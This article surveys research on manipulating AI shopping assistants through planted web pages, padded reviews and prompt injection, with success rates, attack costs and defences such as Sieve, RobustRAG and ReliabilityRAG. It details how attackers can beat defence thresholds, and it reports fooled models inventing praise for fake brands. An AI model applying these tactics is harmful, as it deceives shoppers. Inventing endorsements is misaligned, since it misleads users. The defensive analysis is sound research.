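Larger models were not reliably safer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was fooled three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The models' ranking also changed with the language. When Luo and Chen repeated the test in English with 30 products, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the fake brand 60% of the time, compared with 22% in the matching Chinese categories, though eight of the twelve models stayed within ten percentage points of their Chinese rates.

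Luo and Chen call their results lower bounds because they did not search for the most effective fake text. They tried two other kinds of fake text on a third of the products. In one, they left the real brands in place and added a short promotional paragraph to each of the three pages. This fooled the models 25% of the time on average, compared with 38% for swapped names on the same products. Replacing each page with a complete fake review raised the rate to 78%. The complete reviews most closely resemble what the Liqing software produced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model they fooled less often than the swapped names did.

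In another respect, the test makes the attack easier than it is in practice. It gives the fake brand the top three search results, while a real operator has to get its pages there. The rates apply only after an operator has done so.

Getting a page to the top may not be very hard, because the first result is often on a site where anyone can post. Luo and Chen sorted the saved pages by who can publish on the site. User-generated sites, such as forums and blog platforms, supplied 52% of the first results but only about a quarter of the second and third. Of the 225 searches, 74% had at least one page from such a site in the top three. A new forum post won't necessarily rank first, but it benefits from the forum's standing.

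### One page or several

Luo and Chen also varied the number of altered pages, starting with the top result, then the top two, and so on. They tested six open-weight models on three categories of digital products. The averages below are calculated from the published rates for each model.

| Pages altered, from the top | Average of six models | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|---|
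| 1 | 13% | 2% | 27% |
| 2 | 25% | 7% | 49% |
| 3 | 36% | 16% | 64% |
| 5 | 50% | 27% | 78% |
| 7 | 62% | 36% | 91% |
| 10 | 78% | 44% | 100% |

A single altered page had little effect unless it came first. When Luo and Chen altered a lower page instead of the first, the six models together recommended the fake brand only 1% to 4% of the time, depending on the page's position. The best position in ACES and ABxLab depended on the model, but in Luo and Chen's tests the first page had the most influence on nearly every model.

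Altering the lower pages became useful once the first page also named the fake brand. Altering only the second page fooled the models 2% of the time, but altering it along with the first fooled them 25% of the time on average, up from 13% with the first page alone. The second page apparently serves as confirmation, which supports the operators' practice of planting several articles that agree.

Returns diminished more slowly than with fake users on MovieLens. The first three pages produced a little under half of the effect of all ten, and each page after that added at least five points. An operator therefore has a reason to keep paying for articles, up to the number of pages the assistant reads.

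These rates probably understate what one page can do for other kinds of product. The three digital categories were the hardest of the fifteen to manipulate in the main test, and Luo and Chen did not test restaurants or supplements using only one altered page.

### Restaurants and phones

With three altered pages, the average model recommended the fake brand for 22.8% of phones and computers and 81.7% of restaurants.

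| Category | Fake brand recommended, average of twelve models |
|---|---|
| Restaurants | 81.7% |
| Personal services | 60.6% |
| Supplements | 60.0% |
| Skincare | 56.7% |
| Clothing | 48.9% |
| Makeup | 32.8% |
| Hotels | 31.7% |
| Home appliances | 30.0% |
| Phones and computers | 22.8% |

Luo and Chen suspected that models resist a fake brand when they already know the real ones. To test this, they asked the six open models for recommendations without giving them any web pages, and measured how far the models agreed. For each pair of models, they divided the number of brands that both had named by the number that either had named:

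J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of brands the two models name. If each model names five phone brands and three brands appear on both lists, the models have named seven different brands, and J is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43.

The more the models agreed about a category, the less often the fake brand fooled them. The correlation across the 15 categories was −0.65, so agreement accounts for about 42% of the variation between categories. The link is moderately strong, but it comes from only 15 data points and doesn't prove that knowledge of brands protects a model.

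Another possible explanation is the number of different brands in the search results. The ten pages about a type of restaurant were mainly about nine different restaurants on average, so a fake restaurant that took over three pages usually had more pages in its favour than any real one. For phones and computers, the ten pages were mainly about fewer than seven brands, so a real brand was more likely to be the main subject of several pages. On four of the six open models, the number of different real brands on the pages in a category predicted its fooled rate better than the other measures Luo and Chen tried.

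Both explanations fit the MovieLens result that films with few ratings were the easiest to push. Unlike collaborative filtering, a language model also has genuine evidence from what it learned about brands in training. However, this knowledge favours established brands, so it would count against genuine new brands as well as fake ones.

The English results followed the same order. The twelve models recommended the fake brand 43% of the time for smartphones, 58% for skincare products and 87% for restaurants in San Francisco.

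### Reasoning and invented praise

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Luo and Chen tested two small models with and without this reasoning, and both were fooled by fakes more often with it. Qwen3.5-9B was fooled 57% of the time with reasoning and 39% without it. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the rates were 80% and 72%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because both models were fooled less often in the main test (46% and 73%), where they also used reasoning.

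Longer reasoning did correlate with resistance. The reasoning was typically about 8,000 characters long when a model mentioned the fake brand but rejected it, and only about 1,300 when the model was fooled or never mentioned the brand. This doesn't mean that more reasoning would have protected the fooled models, because a model may write more when it has already detected something odd.

More reasoning did help GPT-5.6 Sol in the CAVEAT marketplaces, perhaps because it could identify the best product by comparing specifications and prices. In FORGE, nothing on the pages shows that the Lange phone doesn't exist, so a model that reads them carefully mostly finds more praise for it.

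Fooled models also added praise that was not on the altered pages. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended an invented brand of screen protector called Langyu. Claude wrote that people in technical communities often recommended it and that it had survived repeated drop tests. DeepSeek called it the king of value and reputation. Across the benchmark, answers that recommended a fake brand contained between 1.5 and 11 times as many phrases like these as answers that did not.

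A recommender may predict a rating of 5 for Eve's book, but it can't make up readers who loved it, as an assistant can. A shopper who relies on an assistant may therefore see stronger evidence for a fake product than the seller planted.

### Four defences and their costs

Luo and Chen first tried instructing the models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands without endorsements from several independent sources, and to rank such brands lower or leave them out. With this instruction, the average fooled rate rose from 43% to 53%.

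The instruction mostly harmed models available only through their developers' services. The rate rose from 40% to 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 48% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 21% to 51% for GPT-5.4 and from 13% to 44% for Gemini 3 Flash. The six open models improved by an average of three percentage points. The instruction did the most harm for phones and computers, where the models had been safest.

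Luo and Chen think that the instruction makes a model attend to a name it would otherwise have ignored. The wording may also contribute, because it calls for support from several sources. The fake brand appears on three seemingly unrelated pages, while many real brands appear on only one, so a model that followed the instruction literally could reasonably prefer the fake.

Two other defences removed suspicious brands from the finished answer. One kept only brands that the same model had also named without web pages. The other kept only brands that appeared on a minimum number of the ten pages. A fourth defence reordered the pages before the model read them, putting sites with professional editors first, shops second and user-generated sites last.

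| Defence | Fake recommendations removed | Genuine recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only brands the model already names | 95% | 68% |
| Brand must appear on 3 of 10 pages | 2% | 49% |
| Brand must appear on 4 of 10 pages | 90% | 63% |
| Brand must appear on 5 of 10 pages | 91% | 74% |
| Reorder pages by type of site | 17% | None |

The filter based on the model's own knowledge would make the web search nearly pointless, since the assistant could no longer recommend anything it hadn't learned in training. It would also exclude every new brand, including legitimate ones.

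The page-count filter worked with a threshold of four pages because Luo and Chen had altered only three. An operator who knew the threshold could plant a fourth article for a few dozen yuan. Raising the threshold to five would then remove three quarters of the genuine recommendations, and the operator could still plant a fifth article. PORE also relies on agreement, but its guarantee holds only when the number of fakes is capped, and the open web has no such cap.

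Luo and Chen tested reordering the pages, without removing any, on six models. All six were fooled by the fake brand less often, and their combined rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1%. The new order corrected 219 answers, but it also spoiled 106 that had been correct by moving an altered page up.

The test may understate how well this defence works. Luo and Chen altered the top three pages whatever site they were on, and they classified only about a third of those pages as user-generated. The rest were on shops' and publishers' sites, which the reordering left near the top or moved higher. A seller who can post only on forums would probably have less success against the defence. But Li told CCTV that many websites publish paid articles, some of them hundreds a day, so a list of trustworthy sites would have to exclude any that sell space.

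Song Xiangqing, of the Commerce Economy Association of China, has proposed something similar, a "white list" of trusted sources for AI systems. Such a list would work best for products that professional reviewers cover, like phones, where the models were already the hardest to fool. Few editors review neighbourhood restaurants or masseurs, and most of what an assistant can read about them comes from the public.

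An expert quoted by Caixin Global recommends that users ask several AI tools and compare their answers. This would expose a mistake that only one of them makes, but it gives less protection against planted pages, because different assistants may fetch the same ones. In CCTV's test, two chatbots agreed that the Apollo-9 was a good buy.

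## Padding reviews on JD and Taobao

An AI shopping assistant that compares products within one store relies heavily on customer reviews, and a single product may have hundreds. *ANTIDOTE* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a product climbs in a model's ranking as more of its reviews contain added text. This test is the closest counterpart to the MovieLens experiments, because the model must combine many customers' opinions into one ranking. The paper also presents a defence called Sieve, which stops repeated claims from adding up.

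### Praise without content

Hou and colleagues collected 2,085 products and 131,459 reviews from JD and Taobao, two large Chinese shopping sites. They searched both sites for the same 20 kinds of product, from tissues to laptops, and saved 40 lists of 46 to 60 products each. The average product had 63 reviews.

About 20% of the text in 10,000 of the reviews described or judged something specific, such as noise, comfort or delivery, according to a language model that marked every such passage. Much of the rest was general enthusiasm, so a seller can add more of it without making a review look unusual.

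To test whether such text affects rankings, Hou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, rank the products using the original reviews. They then added one sentence of empty praise to the end of some of the last-ranked product's reviews, starting with 20% and ending with all of them. The added sentences expressed delight or claimed popularity but mentioned no feature of the product.

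Both models ranked the target higher, and it rose further each time more of its reviews contained the praise. Some of the rise could be chance, because a product ranked last can only stay there or improve in the next ranking, but chance would not explain why the rise kept growing.

A real seller can't edit other customers' reviews, so these percentages are not attack sizes in the MovieLens sense. The largest attack altered every review the target had, which most resembles the case of a new product whose seller has recruited all its reviewers. The test also kept the number of reviews fixed, so it does not show what happens when a seller adds new ones.

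### Why repetition sways a model

Other experiments have tested whether models treat repetition as evidence. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models news reports containing false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge to rely on. The table gives the share of these claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Ten identical reports | Three, with a note that they share one source |
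|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

The two small models accepted the claims far more often with three copies than with one, but less often with ten copies than with three. The note made no significant difference to the small models, but it stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting any of the claims. Without the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording.

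Rewording one document can change a model's answer more often than adding new evidence. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that contradicted their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of a single document changed 70% to 77% of the answers, compared with 63% to 68% for separate documents. But when separate documents did change an answer, fewer of them were needed. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) likewise found that models favoured repeated information even when no new source supported it.

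A defence that looks for matching text would miss the reworded copies. Metales and colleagues' text-matching detector linked 92% of lightly edited news reports to their originals, but none of the 600 versions that language models had rewritten. A defence has to compare what reviews mean to stop reworded copies from having a cumulative effect.

### How Sieve works

Sieve uses a language model to turn a product's reviews into a short table, and the ranking model receives this table instead of the reviews.

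First, Sieve extracts claims from each review. A claim is an opinion or observation about a specific attribute, and Sieve marks it as positive or negative. A review can yield several claims if it covers several attributes, or none if it contains only general praise.

Sieve then merges claims that mean the same thing. It gives each claim a standard label with an attribute, an aspect of that attribute, and a positive or negative rating. "Lasts 40 minutes" and "runs for ages on one charge" both become a positive claim about the battery's running time.

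Finally, it records whether each label occurs at all:

x(a,d,s) = max 1[ ψ(e) = (a,d,s) ]

Here a is the attribute, d is the aspect, s is positive or negative, and ψ(e) is the label that Sieve gives to claim e. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the claim has the given label and 0 otherwise. The maximum runs over all the claims about the product, so x is 1 once one claim matches, and further matches don't raise it. If a sum replaced the maximum, x would be the number of matching claims.

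Five invented reviews of a cordless vacuum show the effect.

| Review | Labels |
|---|---|
| "The battery lasts 40 minutes, enough for my whole flat." | Battery, running time, positive |
| "Runs for ages on one charge. I adore it!" | Battery, running time, positive |
| "Everybody needs one of these." | None |
| "Quiet enough to use while the baby sleeps, but the battery died after two months." | Noise, loudness, positive; battery, lifespan, negative |
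| "I barely get ten minutes out of the battery." | Battery, running time, negative |

For a positive claim about running time, the five claims give 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their sum is 2, but their maximum is 1. The ranking model receives this table:

| Attribute | Aspect | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Running time | 1 | 1 |
| Battery | Lifespan | 0 | 1 |
| Noise | Loudness | 1 | 0 |

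The table stays the same if the seller adds a sentence of empty praise to all five reviews or buys 50 more reviews praising the running time. But a single false review saying that the vacuum picks up pet hair would add a row.

In practice, a language model does the extracting and merging and can make mistakes. With empty praise in every review, the target still rose two places on both ranking models. When the attacker knew how Sieve worked and wrote the praise accordingly, the target rose five places on GPT-5.5 and seven on Qwen3.5.

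### Fabricated claims and rival defences

For a stronger attack, Hou and colleagues then had a language model write false claims about specific attributes, which they inserted into the target's reviews. The table shows how many places the target rose when 20%, 60% and 100% of its reviews contained these claims.

| Defence | GPT-5.5: 20% | 60% | 100% | Qwen3.5: 20% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
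| None | 13 | 28 | 40 | 18 | 33 | 44 |
| Warning in the instructions | 12 | 25 | 37 | 16 | 24 | 39 |
| SCI-Defense | 13 | 23 | 32 | 14 | 20 | 35 |
| SafeGEO | 10 | 21 | 30 | 13 | 22 | 30 |
| Sieve | 10 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

The lists averaged 52 products, so a rise of 40 places takes a product from last to about 12th. Because the assistant recommends ten products, an average rise of this size could determine whether a shopper sees the target. Hou and colleagues do not report how often the target reached the top ten. With Sieve, the same attack on GPT-5.5 raises the target only to about 38th.

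Without a defence, the returns from altering reviews diminished more slowly than on MovieLens, where the first quarter of the fake users produced most of the effect. The first 20% of altered reviews produced only a third of the total rise on GPT-5.5, so a seller would have reason to keep paying for more.

Sieve removes most of that incentive. Raising the share of manipulated reviews from 20% to 100% gained the target 27 places on GPT-5.5 without a defence, but only four with Sieve. Sieve was much less effective against the first false claims, reducing the rise at 20% only from 13 places to 10, no better than SafeGEO. For a product with 63 reviews, 20% is about 13 reviews, and the formula implies that even one review per false claim could be enough. A single long review might plant several false claims, since Sieve splits it into separate claims.

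The rival defences look for different signs of manipulation. SCI-Defense (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), designed for sellers' own listings, uses a language model to score the text for five persuasive devices, including false urgency and attacks on competitors, and moves suspicious listings to the bottom of the ranking. In the paper's tests, it caught 96% of review-style attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. But the scoring instructions treat plain factual statements as harmless, and the system does not check whether they are true, so a modest lie about a battery can pass.

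In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of protecting assistants from misleading product pages. The most effective was to make the model check each important claim against supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking. With Qwen3.6, this reduced the share of cases in which a flawed product reached the top three from 78% to 39%, compared with 8% when the seller's page was truthful. Telling the models to ignore instructions in the text hardly helped, because many of the misleading pages contained none. Checking for conflicting evidence works best when another source contradicts the seller, but there may be no such source for an invented detail in a customer review.

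Review-style text also withstands simpler filters. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tested filters for unnatural wording, suspicious phrases and excessive length. Fake text that resembled reviews remained the most effective kind overall.

A store could try to remove fake reviews before the model reads them, but Meng and colleagues' experiment suggests that an untrained model is unlikely to be able to do this. The models they tested were also less accurate on longer fakes, and the sellers in the Facebook groups asked for long reviews.

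### What merging adds and what it costs

Hou and colleagues also tested the defence with extraction but without merging. Empty praise in every review then moved the target up 13 places on GPT-5.5 and 17 on Qwen3.5, compared with two on each when claims were merged.

The size of this difference is surprising, because empty praise should yield no claims to merge. Most likely, the extraction step wrongly classifies some of the praise as real claims, and merging then reduces their effect. If so, the defence depends on merging even against the simpler attack.

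Sieve increased the text the models processed per recommendation from about 87,000 tokens (word fragments) to 150,000, a 72% increase. Each recommendation took GPT-5.5 23 seconds instead of 20, and Qwen3.5 20 seconds instead of 16. Hou and colleagues suggest preparing the tables in advance and reusing them, which would reduce the processing needed for each answer, though a store would have to update the tables as reviews arrived.

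Discarding the counts did not make ordinary recommendations worse. A separate language model used the original reviews to judge whether each recommended product suited the shopper. On Taobao, GPT-5.5 averaged 5.6 suitable products out of ten without Sieve and 5.7 with it. The complete system also searches for a wider range of products. Removing merging from that system while keeping extraction slightly lowered its score.

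This is reassuring, but it is an average over many products. On MovieLens, such an average hid the damage to the attacked films. Sieve could do well on average and still be wrong about the few products for which the number of complaints matters most.

### Three hundred complaints or one

Suppose 300 buyers report that a vacuum's battery fails within two months, and one fake review makes the same complaint about a competitor's vacuum. Sieve gives both products a 1 for negative claims about battery lifespan. If at least one review of each vacuum also praises its battery life, the two rows are identical, so the model that ranks the vacuums can't distinguish 300 complaints from one.

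Hou and colleagues state that repeated claims have no extra effect, which is the purpose of the design. They acknowledge that Sieve does not check whether claims are true and that false ones can still change the ranking. They do not discuss what shoppers lose when the counts disappear; that loss is a direct inference from the formula.

The table can also lose the severity of a complaint. In the invented reviews, a battery that lasts 10 minutes and one that lasts 25 would both produce a negative claim about running time. The label could be more precise, but the formula keeps only the label.

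Nuke attacks may therefore become easier. When a model reads all the reviews, 300 honest ones can outweigh one false complaint, but in Sieve's table that complaint gets a full entry of its own. Hou and colleagues define the attacker as someone promoting a product and tested only that case, so they did not measure how far an invented defect would lower a competitor. The most damaging false complaint might be about a problem that honest customers have no reason to mention. Reviewers rarely say that their vacuum has not caught fire, for example, so a false report of a fire would have no positive claim beside it. By the earlier estimate, a negative review of a $25 product would cost $27.37, so trying this would be cheap.

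Counting everything would bring back the original attack. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proved that no rule based only on the text of reports can always handle both copies and independent reports correctly. Suppose two reports agree, and each is right 70% of the time. If the second is a copy of the first, the chance that they are right is still 70%. If they are independent, it is about 84%. Because the text is the same in both cases, the rule must give the same answer, so it will be off by at least seven percentage points in one of them. Resnick and Sami had found a similar trade-off for ratings, where resisting more fakes meant discarding more honest information.

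Between these extremes, m related reports are worth fewer than m independent ones:

Effective number of reports = m ÷ [ 1 + ρ × (m − 1) ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the reports' errors, from 0 for independent reports to 1 for copies. If ρ is 0.05, 300 complaints count as about 19 independent ones, and if ρ is 0.2, as about five. Sieve in effect always sets ρ to 1, so it counts them as one. Bara's formula is exact only for numerical estimates whose errors are normally distributed and all equally correlated, so for reviews it is a rough guide.

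Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much accuracy is lost by counting related reports only once. Each test case had two sources that made three reports each, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. One rule counted all six reports as independent, and the other used only the first from each source. The table shows the average squared difference between each rule's estimate and the correct probability.

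| Correlation between reports from one source | Count all six | Count each source once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0 |

Counting each source once worked better than counting every report when the reports were closely related, but worse when they were not. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without special instructions. When Shao and colleagues told them to count each source once, both followed the instruction in all 744 cases with independent reports, and their squared error rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

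Sieve discards more than this rule does, because it counts a claim once even if hundreds of separate customers make it. Buyers who each test their own vacuum are much closer to independent than reviewers who work for the same seller. A store could use its records to estimate how independent reviewers are, for example by checking whether those who make the same claim also review the same unrelated products, as He and colleagues did. It could then treat 300 unconnected complaints as many pieces of evidence and 50 connected ones as only a few. An outside assistant that sees only the review text would have to guess whether the reviewers are connected.

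## Reading each review in isolation

A defence can limit what any single review can do, whereas Sieve stops repeated claims from adding up. A model reads each review separately and passes on only a restricted result, such as a score or a label. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) use a product recommender as one of ten case studies of such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They focus on prompt injection, so they say little about reviews that merely make false claims.

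### A recommender for toasters

The recommender in their example is deliberately simple. A shopper names a type of product, such as a toaster, and the software searches one online store and summarises each product's benefits and drawbacks from its customer reviews. The software can't buy anything. The attacker can post reviews and wants to boost one product or discredit others.

The obvious design puts all the reviews into one prompt. A single review can then include an instruction to recommend a particular toaster, and that instruction can affect every product in the comparison.

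Making the model cite a review for each benefit and drawback helps a little. But the shopper has to check the citations and perhaps count them, since one drawback may come from a single review and another from dozens. The citations also don't show why the model left a product out, so an attack on a competitor may go unnoticed.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a map-reduce design more secure. In the map step, a model reads one review at a time and fills in a fixed form with entries like "good price", "easy to use" and "looks nice". In the reduce step, the software combines the forms and recommends the products that did best. If the software accepts only, say, a number for each entry, a form can't carry a planted instruction the way a free-text summary could. The reduce step can be ordinary code that no single input can sway much, or a language model that receives only the checked forms.

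Suppose a review of vacuum A contains an instruction to rank every other vacuum last. The model reading that review can only fill in a form about A. At worst, it ticks every box on the form, and the seller could have got the same result from an ordinary fake review full of praise. To hurt vacuum B, the seller would have to post a review of B.

A false review praising a vacuum's battery still counts, because the model correctly records the praise. If 38 of the vacuum's 63 reviews praise the battery, adding one false review raises the share from 60% to 61%, and adding 30 raises it to 73%. Unlike Sieve, this design can distinguish 300 complaints from one, but a seller can still raise the share by buying more false reviews.

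Someone also has to choose the form's entries in advance, and a shopper who knows little about toasters may leave out an important one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model propose the entries, but a form that covers price, ease of use and looks still has no space for a report that the toaster caught fire.

### One vote per page

Counting answers can also protect against lies, as long as most sources are honest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to web pages in a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question several times, normally using one page each time, and the software combines the answers, a method the paper calls isolate-then-aggregate.

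If the question has a fixed set of possible answers, each page supplies one vote and the most common answer wins. Fakes cannot change the winner if:

V₁ − V₂ > f

Here f is the number of fake pages, and V₁ and V₂ are the honest pages' votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. The fake pages can add at most f votes to the runner-up, which is too few to match the leading answer's total. This guarantee holds whatever the fake pages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

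Open questions are harder, because two pages can give the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that occur in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from these keywords alone. At the default setting for short answers, a keyword must occur in at least two of ten answers, so an attacker needs two fake pages to get an invented brand onto the list. The operator can raise the threshold, but that also removes more keywords from honest pages.

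Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on general questions rather than shopping, using ten Google Search pages per question. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model. RobustRAG used votes for the multiple-choice questions and keywords for the rest.

| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed against any one fake page |
|---|---|---|---|
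| Multiple-choice questions | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The defence barely reduced accuracy on questions with short answers, but scores on the biographies fell by nearly ten points because keywords leave out so much. Another version combines the model's predictions for each successive word instead of using keywords. With this version, biography scores fell by only 1.2 points, but the guaranteed score was lower, at 38.8. In tests with another small model, RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as the undefended system.

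The last column is a worst case, and RobustRAG did better against the attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried. On RealtimeQA, one page with an order made the undefended model give the attacker's answer 97% of the time, and one page with false statements did so 76% of the time. RobustRAG with keywords cut these rates to 12% and 11%. It works about equally well against orders and false statements because the attacker controls only one answer in ten either way.

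### Ten pages and a growing number of fakes

Suppose an assistant is searching for the quietest vacuum and finds ten honest pages. The third, sixth and ninth pages name vacuum B, and the other seven name vacuum A. Fake pages that all name B then enter the results. Because the assistant always reads ten pages, each fake pushes out the lowest-ranked honest page.

| Fake pages | Honest votes for A | Honest votes for B | A's lead | Guarantee holds | Final vote, A to B |
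|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 | Yes | 7 to 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | Yes | 6 to 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Yes | 6 to 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | No | 5 to 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | No | 4 to 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No | 4 to 6 |

The guarantee no longer holds with three fakes, and B wins with four. An invented brand would need five to win, since no honest page names it. If all ten honest pages had named A, the guarantee would have held for up to four fakes. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the guaranteed accuracy also fell to zero when five of the ten pages were fake.

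Voting offers much less protection if honest sources recommend many different things. In Luo and Chen's saved search results, the main subjects of ten pages about one type of restaurant were nine different restaurants. If each page voted for its main subject, one restaurant would get two votes and the other eight would get one each. A single fake page could produce a tie, and three fake pages naming an invented restaurant would make it win outright.

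### Keeping the pages that agree

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) tried to lose less information in *ReliabilityRAG*. Their system also has the model answer from each page separately, but then uses a second, smaller model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the main model reads those pages in full. If two sets are equally large, the system keeps the one with higher-ranked pages.

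The table shows results for GPT-4o mini when one of ten pages contained an order.

| Task | Defence | No attack | Order in the first page | Order in the tenth page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | None | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| RealtimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | None | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
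| Biographies, score out of 100 | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost about one point on each task when there was no attack, while RobustRAG lost almost 20 on the biographies. However, ReliabilityRAG's final step gives up some of the safety of isolation, because if a fake page gets past the contradiction check, the main model reads it in full and may follow its instructions.

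Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the pages are fake and the contradiction checker makes few enough mistakes, the chance that any fake gets through shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. If the checker never makes a mistake, the system keeps exactly the honest pages as long as fewer than half are fake.

Shopping advice doesn't fit these conditions well, because honest reviewers often disagree. With ten honest pages, the proof requires any two of them to appear contradictory less than 5% of the time. In the vacuum example, 21 of the 45 pairs of honest pages (47%) contradict each other. A more lenient checker could treat two different recommendations as compatible, but then a page recommending an invented brand would not contradict anything either.

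Preferring high-ranked pages helps only if the attacker can't get a page to the top of the results. With three fakes in the vacuum example, each side has five pages. A wins if the fakes rank at the bottom, but B wins if one of them ranks first. Shen and colleagues argue that search engine companies have spent more than two decades learning to keep manipulated pages out of the top results. Xiang and colleagues consider rankings too easy to manipulate to count as evidence. Luo and Chen's results support Xiang and colleagues' view, since open forums and blog platforms often ranked first.

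### Who vouches for the voters

Both guarantees assume a limit on the number of fakes. Xiang and colleagues justify theirs by arguing that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked websites. They add that if malicious pages outnumber useful honest ones, even a person could not answer correctly from the pages alone.

But in the vacuum example, a seller can win the vote with four planted articles, without taking over most of the results or hacking any website. At 50 yuan each, the articles would cost about $29 to publish, although getting them into the top ten may cost more. The voting rule counts them as four separate sources, even if the same person wrote them all.

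Honest pages may not be independent either. If all seven pages that name A repeat its maker's press release, A has seven votes based on one piece of evidence. Two fake pages still can't change the result, but it may already have been wrong without them.

Reviews are easier to outvote than search results because the number of reviews isn't fixed. If 30 customers call a vacuum noisy and 15 call it quiet, 16 fake accounts calling it quiet can reverse the majority. Reading each review in isolation doesn't prevent this, because each fake review still produces a valid answer. If opening an account is free, one person can cast as many of these sybil votes as the attack needs.

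The vote becomes meaningful again if someone vouches that the accounts belong to different people, or at least makes extra accounts expensive. The influence limiter likewise needed a limit on the number of fake accounts. If a store accepted reviews only from buyers, the 16 fake reviews would cost about $310, at the earlier figure of $19.37 each.

An assistant searching the open web could give one vote to each publisher rather than to each page. RobustRAG can group neighbouring search results so that they share a vote, and grouping them by owner instead would give a seller with a hundred websites only one vote. The assistant would first have to find out who owns the sites, which the seller has a strong incentive to hide.

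### What stores tell outside assistants

A store could supply some of this missing information by telling assistants which reviewers bought the product and what else each reviewer has reviewed. Stores now have standard ways to send product data to assistants, but the published specifications for three of them mostly cover products and sellers.

OpenAI's *Product feed schema* defines the data that merchants upload for ChatGPT. Each item must include the seller's name. The merchant can also supply an average star rating and the number of reviews, but the feed does not include the reviews themselves. Google, by contrast, keeps reviews outside the merchant's feed, according to Search Engine Land.

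The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a shared format that lets AI agents search shops' catalogues and buy from them. Google introduced it in January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes*. UCP's *Catalog Capability* defines a product's rating as an average, the limits of the scale and an optional count of reviews. It has no standard field for a reviewer's identity, purchases or history, although the protocol does let an agent's operator send the shop the buyer's IP address to help prevent abuse.

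Shopify's catalogue for outside agents builds on UCP. The *Global Catalog extension* adds the seller's ID, web address and domain. In a beta version, agents can also search products from merchants' own websites outside Shopify, but Shopify does not verify that data. The sample responses in *Global Catalog MCP* include an average rating and a count, but no reviews.

| Information | OpenAI's product feed | UCP catalogue | Shopify's Global Catalog |
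|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's identity | Name required, web address optional | Optional | Name, ID, web address and domain |
| Average rating and number of reviews | Optional, from the merchant | Optional | When available |
| Text of reviews | Not included | No standard field | None in the sample responses |
| Whether reviewers bought the product | No field | No standard field | None in the sample responses |
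| Reviewers' other reviews | No field | No standard field | None in the sample responses |

Unlike a rating, a product description can contain instructions for the assistant, and OpenAI's guidelines allow merchants about 5,000 characters for the description. The assistant cannot discount suspicious reviews in an average rating, because the store or merchant has already combined them with the honest ones.

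Shopify lets agents filter out products with low ratings or few reviews. The example in its documentation sets a minimum of 4.5 stars and ten reviews. If an agent used that filter, the seller of a new product would know to buy ten fake reviews averaging at least 4.5 stars, which would cost about $194.

An assistant can still visit the product page and read whatever the store publishes there, including any "Verified Purchase" labels. UCP also lets shops attach their own data to a product, so a shop could add the number of verified buyers among its reviewers. But the protocol doesn't define that number, so an assistant would have to learn what each shop means by it and decide whether to believe it.
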